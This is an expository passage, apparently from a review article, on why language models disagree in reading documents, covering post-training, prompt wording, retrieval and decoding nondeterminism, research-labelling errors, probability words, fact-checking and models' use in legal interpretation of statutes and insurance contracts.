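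p(new) ∝ p(old) × exp(r/β),

where r is an answer's score and β sets how firmly the method holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the pretrained model is equally likely to return a bare date and a date with a warning that the starting day is unclear. If the bare date scores one point higher and β is 0.5, the odds in its favour become e² to 1, and the model returns it 88% of the time. A developer whose raters reward caution could start with the same pretrained model and get the opposite habit.

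A house style can affect a reading by determining whether the user hears about the second date. The earlier comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT suggests that post-training can greatly affect how models perform document tasks.

### Prompts, hidden instructions and retrieved text

The model also responds to the words around the notice. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that formatting changes that keep the meaning the same, such as different spacing or separators, could change Llama 2 13B's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from an old model, but Reiter and colleagues found in their tweet-labelling experiment that the layout of a task still affected newer models' labels.

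Different models also respond to different words. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected each model's output. The rankings barely correlated between model families, at 0.12 for Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3. The exception was o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, with a correlation of 0.44. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore do little to improve another's output, and a comparison that uses only that prompt will favour the model it was tuned on.

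Worked examples in the prompt can also make a model's results depend more on the position of the answer. When Li and colleagues added five examples to their multiple-choice questions, with no step-by-step reasoning, the gap between answer positions rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

Providers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see, ahead of the user's request. If one product is instructed to report the earliest possible deadline and another to answer briefly, they may give different dates even if they run the same model. A provider can also change these instructions without changing the model's weights. Anyone who compares two products without seeing their system prompts is comparing both the models and the instructions.

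When a document is too long or one of many, a program called a retriever often selects the passages that the model receives. Dense retrievers use embeddings to select passages, and they also have position biases. *PosIR* (2026) found that most embedding models favoured information near the start of a document, while one, NV-Embed-v2, favoured information near the end. If the supplier's exception is on the last page, a retriever that favours the start may leave it out, and the model would then miss the exception even if it read the passages it received correctly.

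Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, traced much of this bias to training data. They fine-tuned eight models with different designs on questions whose answers came from the beginning, middle or end of documents. All eight came to favour the position that was most common in their training data. Training on an even mix of the three positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%.

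### Decoding, and why temperature zero is not enough

Decoding turns the network's scores into a token. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how much the settings matter when 35 open-weight models answer questions about supplied documents. For the six models compared, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Switching between NVIDIA and AMD chips moved it by less than a point for most models. These averages can hide changes in individual answers. Accuracy across all 35 models spanned 72 points, partly because they ranged from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters and the very small ones did badly.

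A temperature of 0 was the most accurate setting in about 60% of cases. It also made some models fall into endless repetition up to 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where repeated runs should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature zero with the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. Both are true, so different texts don't necessarily mean that the model read the request differently.

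The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and a language model adds up very long lists of numbers.

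Servers process requests from several users in batches. The batch size affects how the software divides each sum among the processor's cores, and therefore the order of the additions, so the same request can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This rarely matters when one token scores far above the rest, but if "1 April" and "5 April" are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their ranking.

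Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences between runs to batch size, which can change the order in which a model adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish their work, but the lab points out that the calculations a model uses to generate text normally don't depend on that order, and that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time. When its engineers rewrote the relevant operations to keep the order of additions fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 runs matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on the fix in SGLang, its software for running models.

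If every run were identical, a model's answers would be reproducible but no more accurate. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to and with the options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Repeating a run is a good way to find near ties between answers, but it will not expose mistakes this stable.

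### Equal scores and different behaviour

Models can disagree widely even when the prompt and decoding are fixed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. Rounding may explain a little of this, but probably not much.

Models with similar scores can still disagree on many questions. If two models each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly, they may miss the same 30 or a completely different 30, in which case they disagree on 60.

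Yang and Wang relate their result to underspecification, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues described in 2022. Many sets of weights may fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other data. For example, if every notice in a training set arrived on the day it was dated, a model that counts from the date on the notice and a model that counts from arrival would give the same deadlines, both in training and on a test made from similar notices. The random seed could determine which rule a model learned, and the difference would only show up when a notice arrived after its date, such as after four days in the post.

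Strictly, underspecification applies only to models from the same training process. The models that Yang and Wang compared also differed in data and design, so the disagreement rates don't measure underspecification alone. Michaelov and colleagues found a close match between training runs, but this doesn't rule out underspecification. The average correlation can be high even if the runs differ sharply in a few cases, such as the rare ones where a rule about late post would apply.

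### How much comes from architecture

Comparing commercial models cannot show how much of a disagreement comes from architecture. Adding more models from the same developers doesn't help much, because each developer tends to change data, size and post-training along with the design. To compare the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 tokenizers, Altıntaş and colleagues trained their own models, because the published ones also differ in data and training time.

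The earlier matched experiments found only modest differences in word prediction, but there is reason to expect larger ones on long documents. A transformer's memory grows with the text, whereas Mamba, a recurrent state-space model, compresses everything into a state of fixed size. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct the input from that state and checked what was missing. It found that Mamba clearly loses some kinds of information more than others. Mamba could lose a short exception on page two of a long contract, and the single sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used would not reveal this.

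Diffusion language models differ more radically from the other models here, which write from left to right. A typical diffusion model starts with masked or scrambled text and revises many positions at once over several rounds. None of these matched experiments includes a diffusion model, so they offer no evidence about whether such models interpret documents differently.

The retriever experiment compares the effects of architecture and training data more directly. Before fine-tuning, the encoders, in which each token can draw on the text on both sides, mildly favoured the start of a document. The decoders, in which each token can draw only on earlier text, favoured the end. Fine-tuning on skewed data could reverse either tendency, although traces of the original remained in some models. For position bias in retrievers, at least, training data mattered more than architecture. The same may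 be true when models read the supplier's notice, which is short enough that Mamba's limited memory should make little difference.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Differences in output need not mean that models encode a text differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined the internal activations of 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), tests whether two models treat the same problems as similar to one another. For tables X and Y, which hold the two models' activations with one row per problem and each column centred on zero,

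CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two patterns of similarity match, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The researchers divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their inputs in similar ways but reason differently about them. If this is right, two models could represent the supplier's sentence almost identically and still give different dates.

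The evidence for different reasoning is indirect, because CKA compares activations and does not identify the steps of an argument. Later layers also prepare each model's output in its own vocabulary, which might lower the similarity even if the models reason the same way. A separate analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

The high figure for the early layers also needs caution. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones in the same test, so a high value can come from shared design without any shared understanding. Pairs of models that gave different answers even had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906), so similar activations are a poor predictor of whether two models will agree. Usama and Chang recommend comparing models' outputs to choose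 a varied set.

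## How often models disagree about ordinary documents

Yang and Wang repeated their multiple-choice comparison on GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Models with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 17% to 32% of these questions, close to the 16% to 38% on the larger test. Many questions about documents, unlike exam questions, have no single correct answer, so Yang and Wang also took the texts from two published studies, had models label them in place of the original human coders, and checked whether the studies' findings changed.

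### When disagreement changes a result

One of the studies, published in 2021 by James Kim and four co-authors, was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils at 30 US elementary schools. Trained graders scored the pupils' argumentative essays against a rubric. The programme had an effect size of 0.44 on social studies essays. An effect size is usually the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores. Yang and Wang had eight models score the same essays with the same rubric, then repeated the original analysis with each model's scores.

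All eight models' scores showed a positive and statistically significant effect, consistent with the trial's basic finding. But every model's estimate of the effect was smaller than the human figure, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. On science essays, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

If random scoring errors were the only problem, the effect estimated from each model's scores would be roughly the graders' estimate, 0.44, multiplied by the model's correlation with the graders. Gemma-3-27B had a correlation of 0.65, which would give an effect of about 0.29, but its scores gave 0.35. The model gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, but its scores gave a smaller effect than Gemma's. This suggests that some models' errors differed between the pupils who took the programme and those who did not. The graders made errors too, so 0.44 is a reference point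 rather than the true effect.

The other study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), examined economic news on Russian state television. Crowdworkers had labelled who was held responsible in each news fragment. The broadcaster was about 24 percentage points more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad, according to these labels. Labels from some of the eight models, including gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this finding. Labels from two others, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed it, so that officials seemed to be linked more often to bad news than to good.

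Pairs of labellers, counting the crowdworkers as one labeller, disagreed on 29% to 66% of the fragments. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half. The task allows for disagreement because a report that a minister has announced higher pensions may or may not credit the minister with them, and the models may have judged such cases differently. Anyone can download all eight models, and some have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models might disagree less.

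A model can distort a result like this even if its labels are nearly all correct. Let Y be the true label of a text, Ŷ the model's label and e = Ŷ − Y the error. In a linear regression, the estimates are unbiased only if

E[e | X] = 0,

which means that the errors average out to zero for every combination of the explanatory variables X. A model that misses more cases in one group than in another breaks this condition, however few it misses overall.

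Yang and Wang illustrated the point with 10,000 simulated patient records. Half the patients took an older drug, and half took a new antibiotic that raised the chance of a side effect such as a rash. Three simulated annotators then labelled which records mentioned the side effect.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the new drug (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
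| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

For example, suppose 40% of patients on the new drug and 30% of those on the old one get a rash, a gap of 10 points. Randomly flipping 15% of the labels changes the 40% to 43% (0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 60) and the 30% to 36%, so the gap shrinks to 7 points. The second annotator records 30% and 29.7%, which reduces the gap to 0.3 points. The third records 38.8% and 21%, which widens it to 17.8 points.

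The third annotator's estimate is off by 0.43, only slightly more than the random annotator's 0.38, so the simulation doesn't justify choosing inaccurate models. But a researcher can allow for random flips because they always pull an estimate towards zero. Uneven errors can push it in either direction, and a researcher can't tell which from an accuracy score.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion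 as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures average the rate of false alarms with the rate of missed or reversed effects. Someone who declared "no difference" half the time and otherwise guessed the direction would score 62.5%, so even the smallest models did better than guessing. Missed effects were more common than false alarms.

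Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a p-value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with a model's labels, the result counts as a missed effect, although the p-value has barely changed. Baumann and colleagues found that closeness to the significance threshold was the strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion, with error rates near 70% for p-values around 0.05. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind current ones.

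A dishonest researcher could get many more wrong results by choosing whichever model and prompt gave the desired answer. Eighteen models and at least five prompts give 90 or more sets of labels for the same texts, and only one set has to produce that answer. With the combinations Baumann and colleagues tested, such a researcher could find a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. The researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse 68.3% of them.

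Using a small set of human labels and discarding the model's was often the best protection against false positives. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, while combining human and model labels without a statistical correction gave 30% to 40%. The corrections brought false positives down to normal levels but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

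### Same position, different themes

Models' labels can be compared directly when they come from a fixed list, but when models choose their own labels, it is harder to tell whether they disagree at all. Both situations arise in the public comments that Najera and colleagues studied. The comments responded to new rules that the US Department of Agriculture had proposed on what food shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The proposal drew 1,260 comments. Agencies must summarize such comments for officials, so a model that sorts them affects which arguments the officials see.

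The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to say whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and to name its main argument in one or two words. They wrote five versions of the prompt. One was very short, one used headings and bullet points, one replaced words with near-synonyms, one told the model to act as a senior policy analyst, and one explained every field with examples.

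Every model averaged between 93% and 96% accuracy at identifying support or opposition in 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. Mistral Medium produced an average of 137 different themes, and GPT-5.4 produced 237. Theme lists from the same model under two different prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the lists are identical. The average for lists from two different models was 0.03.

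Both figures exaggerate the differences, because the researchers compared raw labels and counted only identical wording as a match. Some of the gap between 0.13 and 0.03 could also come from each model's phrasing habits, which would carry over from prompt to prompt.

To describe the disagreement for each comment, Najera and colleagues counted the theme a model chose most often across its runs as that model's one vote, then sorted the comments into four types. They did this once with the models' own themes and once after giving the models a 17-category rubric that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments.

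| Type | How the four models voted | Own themes | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | They chose two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep theme disagreement | They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | They differed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The researchers say comments with deep disagreement make several arguments at once, so no single label fits. This is true of some comments, such as one from a convenience-store worker who wrote that the shop already stocked more fresh food, that it had other customers to serve and that the required quantities would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "inventory waste", and both are fair readings.

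But one of the paper's examples of deep disagreement looks more like agreement. All 20 labels for it, from four models and five prompts, are about access, including "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". The 78% figure therefore probably reflects differences in wording more than differences in interpretation.

Najera and colleagues argue that the rubric suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. A model that found several of the 17 categories in one comment had to choose one, so two models could give the same label and still disagree about the rest of the comment. This probably happened with some comments. For others, the rubric only stopped the models from using four names for one theme, and they may have agreed all along.

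The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. It has separate categories for "Food access", "Access to Healthy Food", nutrition, health, and the relationship between nutrition and health. A comment supporting the rule because it would help poor families eat better could reasonably go into any of the five. The models chose the same category as the researchers for only 41% to 70% of the comments in the validation set, but with categories this similar, many of the mismatches may not be misreadings. The percentages in the table also rest on fewer distinct texts than the total of 1,260 comments suggests, because 475 of the comments were near-copies of nine form letters.

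Najera and colleagues then added a human annotator. After removing duplicate form letters, they chose 40 comments, ten of each type. The four models and the annotator each labelled the comments independently, then saw labels from the others and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each revised 9 labels, always to a theme that another labeller had suggested. Mistral and Llama each revised 17. The annotator revised 21 of the 40, and 9 of those revisions introduced a theme that no one had suggested in the first round.

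Seeing other labels did not reliably produce agreement. The labels for a short comment about "food deserts", areas with few places to buy fresh food, covered two themes in the first round and four in the second. Seeing other labels could still help the annotator, who had labeled one comment as being about the health of poorer people and broadened that label after seeing a passage a model had quoted.

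The number of new themes from the annotator is hard to interpret. The researchers asked the annotator for a phrase but the models for one or two words, and a phrase such as "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity" leaves more room for a new idea. The count also depends on how the researchers grouped similar labels. Half of Llama's second-round labels were new under automatic grouping, but only 30% were new after the researchers merged related groups by hand. With only one annotator, the experiment can't show how often two people would have disagreed about the same comments.

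### Scales that split in the middle

Two readers can interpret a document differently because of a single word. If a supplier writes that a delay is "unlikely", a planner has to estimate how unlikely, and so does a model that turns the letter into a risk score. Kejriwal (2026), describing research with two colleagues in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80% where a human reader assumes about 65%. The team tested 17 expressions of probability on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0. According to Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the models' numbers differed significantly from people's for 13 of them, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4 was.

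The surrounding text also affected the models' estimates. When the researchers replaced neutral wording with "he" or "she", the estimates varied less from one scenario to the next. The models often gave different estimates when prompted in Chinese than when prompted in English.

Newer models come closer to human usage. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate eleven expressions of probability from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, they tended to give higher numbers than people. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, compared with about 96 for the models.

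The models disagreed most about "possible", which they put at 51 on average, against 37 for people. In this comparison, people also disagreed most about that word. Some take it to mean a chance barely above zero and others a roughly even chance, so the human average may not describe either group.

When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, most models became more consistent from run to run but disagreed more with one another. The request also caused some clear errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90% after misreading the scale.

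In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then separately asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Four models, all small, were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A model that writes "unlikely" in a summary may therefore not recover the original probability when it rereads the summary.

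These experiments presented the words without a real document around them. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and co-authors, which found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. So in practice, a model's reading of "likely" depends partly on what it has learned about the subject.

Knowledge and interpretation are even harder to separate in fact-checking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) compared five models on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a company that sells fact-checking. Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, which benefits if people think a single chatbot is not enough. The models, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, could search the web and had to choose one of five verdicts from "True" to "False". All five gave usable answers on 997 claims,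 and they were not unanimous on 63% of those.

That figure looks higher than the others partly because it counts a claim as a disagreement if even one of the five models differs from the rest. Individual pairs of models gave different verdicts on 24% to 51% of the claims, which is closer to the multiple-choice results. Most of the disagreements were small. On 40% of all claims, the furthest-apart verdicts were one step apart on the scale, such as "True" and "Mostly True". On 23% they were two or more steps apart, and on 3% one model answered "True" and another "False".

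As with the probability words, the models agreed most at the ends of the scale. When at least three of them chose "True" or "False", all five did so about half the time. For the three verdicts in between, this happened about one time in ten. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with the verdicts as an ordered scale, was 0.77.

The widest splits had different causes. Two models called the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" false, one called it true and two called it mostly true. The answer may depend on whether "illegal" is interpreted as requiring a criminal penalty. Another claim, that nobody had archived an obscure album in lossless quality, received verdicts across the whole scale, most likely because the models' searches returned different results. *Beyond Benchmarks* has no human verdicts for these claims, so it can't show which models were right. Some of the disagreement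 may also be random variation, since each model answered only once, or the result of a change of model, since Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Claude Fable 5 on 142 claims.

Human fact-checkers disagree as well. The paper cites a kappa of 0.619 for the people who labelled AVeriTeC, an older collection of real-world claims. The claims, labels and coefficient all differ from those in the model comparison, so this doesn't show that the models agree better than people do. But even perfect models would probably have disagreed on some claims, so the 63% is probably not all due to faults in the models.

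### What predicts disagreement

The openness of the question seems to affect disagreement most. The public-comment study asked the same four models different questions about the same documents. The models differed on support or opposition for 6% to 9% of the comments. They agreed on the stance but chose different themes for 61% of the comments when using the rubric, and for 92% when free to choose their own themes, though different wordings of the same theme inflate the 92% figure.

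Baumann and colleagues found a similar order of importance among the factors behind wrong conclusions. Task characteristics accounted for 21% of the variance their analysis could explain, the model's performance for 8%, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. The error rate was 5% for detecting humour, but it exceeded 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts. The small share for prompts is consistent with how easy it is to cheat by choosing among them, since a prompt can have little effect on average and still reverse a particular result.

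The label scheme can also change how often models disagree without changing how they read. If neighbouring verdicts in the Lenz comparison counted as agreement, the disagreement rate would fall from 63% to 23%. The rubric for public comments removed synonyms, which tends to reduce disagreement, but added overlapping categories, which tends to increase it. A short list of labels doesn't necessarily make a question easy. The models disagreed more often on the narrow question of whether a news report credits an official than they did on graduate-level science.

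Once the question and labels are fixed, the choice of model matters most. Changing the model alone reversed the finding about Russian television, and in the public-comment study the model affected the themes more than the prompt did. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which models will disagree, and the literacy trial showed that agreement with human coders is a poor guide too.

If human disagreement predicted disagreement among models, a researcher could have two people label a sample to find out where models are likely to disagree. The evidence is mixed. People disagree with one another over "possible", and so do models, but Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it. But to get a reliable answer key, they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Agreement on the remaining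 texts was very high for most tasks, with an average alpha of 0.91, so there was little human disagreement to compare with the models' results. A better test would keep the disputed texts and record how both people and models divide on each one.

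## How models interpret laws, contracts and rules of conduct

In 2024, the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on an insurance dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* A contractor had dug a pit and built a retaining wall to install an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). A child was later hurt on it, the family sued, and the contractor claimed on an insurance policy that covered "landscaping". The case seemed to depend on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping.

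US judges often interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker of the language would understand it. This can be hard to determine even for simple words. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the standard example of a park that bans vehicles, where it is unclear whether the ban covers skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. Judges rely on their own sense of the language, dictionaries, and occasionally surveys or searches of large text collections.

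Judge Kevin Newsom, who sat on the case, also tried ChatGPT, which answered that installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping. The court never had to decide that question. The contractor had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment in the insurance application, which was part of the policy under Alabama law, so the insurer won. But Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges consider chatbots as a source of evidence about ordinary meaning. One reason was that their training data ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so it might reflect how most people use words.

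Newsom returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether a person who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them. This time the models gave slightly different answers to the same question. Newsom admits, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, to finding this alarming at first and unremarkable later. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) builds on Newsom's idea that the similarities among many answers may reveal a "common core" of meaning. That seems reasonable where only the wording varies, but the answers could also share a mistake, like the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept repeating in Bradley's test.

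### The case for consulting models

Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, had already proposed using models to interpret contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). The best argument for their proposal is that the alternatives are weak. A judge who relies on intuition consults only one speaker, and dictionaries often leave the judge to choose among several definitions. Surveys are more systematic, but few contract disputes justify the cost. Anyone can query a model for almost nothing, and both sides in a case can run the same query, vary it and show the court the results. Arbel and Hoffman argue that an imperfect model is still useful if it is harder to misuse than existing methods.

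Some comparisons with surveys support this view. In 2020, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published a survey of 2,835 people about which objects count as vehicles. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, used it as a benchmark for ChatGPT. They ran each prompt 100 times because they consider a distribution of replies better evidence than a single "best" reply. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the part of each survey participant and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. That doesn't prove the answers match, though, and GPT-4o may have been trained on the survey's results, a problem Kruse discusses.

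Judges can also be wrong about what most people think. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez compared how judges, lawyers, lay people and models answered questions from past US cases. GPT-4's answers matched the lay majority's on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track public consensus at least as well as courts do. If ordinary meaning is what most people would understand a text to mean, this is a serious reason for judges to consult a model when they have no survey and would otherwise have to guess.

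### Nine ways to ask the same question

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a hearing that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with those from a similar survey. An earlier team had written 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies, asked 1,338 American English speakers whether the policy covered the loss, and collected about 30 answers per dispute. In one dispute, a car policy covers "accessories" and an accident damages the driver's GPS unit. Purushothama and colleagues gave the disputes to GPT-4 and to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and asked about each dispute in nine ways.

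The simplest format asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Other formats reversed the options, added a "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The policy and the facts stayed the same, so a consistent model would have reached the same conclusion in every format. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the conclusion differed between formats.

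That figure comes from a strict test, because a single changed answer across nine formats counts as inconsistency and some of the formats are confusing. One asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, a question the researchers accept is hard for people too. The table gives the share of disputes on which each format led a model away from its most common conclusion.

| Question format | Against the model's usual conclusion |
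|---|---|
| Do you disagree that the person is covered? | 61% |
| Do you agree that the person is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that the person is not covered? | 44% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered | 39% |
| Do you agree that the person is covered? | 24% |
| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered | 24% |
| Is the person not covered? | 24% |
| Is the person covered, no or yes? | 13% |
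| Is the person covered, yes or no? | 9% |

Confusing grammar can't explain all of this. The two formats with lettered options differ only in the order of the options, yet answers to one went against the usual conclusion much more often than answers to the other. Even with the four worst formats excluded, the remaining five produced a unanimous conclusion only 33% of the time.

GPT-4 was much steadier than most other models. It went against its usual conclusion in 18% of its answers, and on 125 of the 138 disputes no more than two formats changed the result. Some of the smaller models barely responded to the facts. When asked the simple yes-or-no question, two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model found all 138 policyholders covered, and an eight-billion-parameter version found none covered. In 84 of the disputes, most people thought the policy covered the loss.

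Purushothama and colleagues also used R² to measure how well each model's probabilities predicted the share of people who answered "covered". R² is the proportion of the variation in the human answers that a straight-line fit accounts for. With its best format, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.52. None of the others exceeded 0.27. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view on 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates GPT-4's accuracy because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between the two verdicts.

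In one of GPT-4's worst misses, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of survey participants agreed. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the gap. GPT-4 was instructed to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub plausibly is one, but the participants may have rejected coverage because paint isn't water.

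These models are old, and most had little post-training. The researchers chose them to test the assumption that exposure to vast amounts of text is enough to make a model a good judge of ordinary meaning. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on fewer formats and collected new human answers. With reasoning switched on, changes in the question had fairly little effect on GPT-5's answers, but they still differed from the human consensus. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but still sometimes give an implausible yes or no. Newer models may therefore be more consistent without matching ordinary readers' judgments much better.

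Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) re-examines five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation*. Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 machine-written rewordings, and Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each dispute. The relative probability of the two possible outcomes shifted considerably with the wording, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of these rewordings changed the text substantially, so part of the shift may be a sensible response to a different question. Their own nine formats barely change the content, so that explanation fits their results less well.

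Inconsistency is a particular problem in court because the parties have a stake in the answer. A litigant could try many prompts and show the judge only an answer that helps their case, just as a dishonest researcher could pick a model and prompt that give a false result. If the opposing side did the same, the judge would at least see that the answer depends on the prompt, but a judge who runs a single query alone would not find this out.

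### Testing models on hidden clauses

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), divide the problem into two parts and call the first the reliability gap. They re-examined examples published by supporters of the method and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the output, often by enough to alter who would win. They compare relying on such an output to relying on a survey of one person, with questions the interviewer made up on the spot.

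The other part, the epistemic gap, would remain even if every run gave the same answer, because that answer might measure something other than the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Purushothama and colleagues suggest that models may draw more on what people write about language, in dictionaries and online forums, than on how people use it. For example, someone might define landscaping as work with plants and still use "landscapers" for the crew that installed the trampoline.

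Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that no experiment can show whether a model's interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible answer key. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, respond by creating an answer key from real contracts. They hid one clause of a contract, described a dispute the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. In one contract, an agency had booked a musician for a concert, but the musician cancelled because of an injury. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

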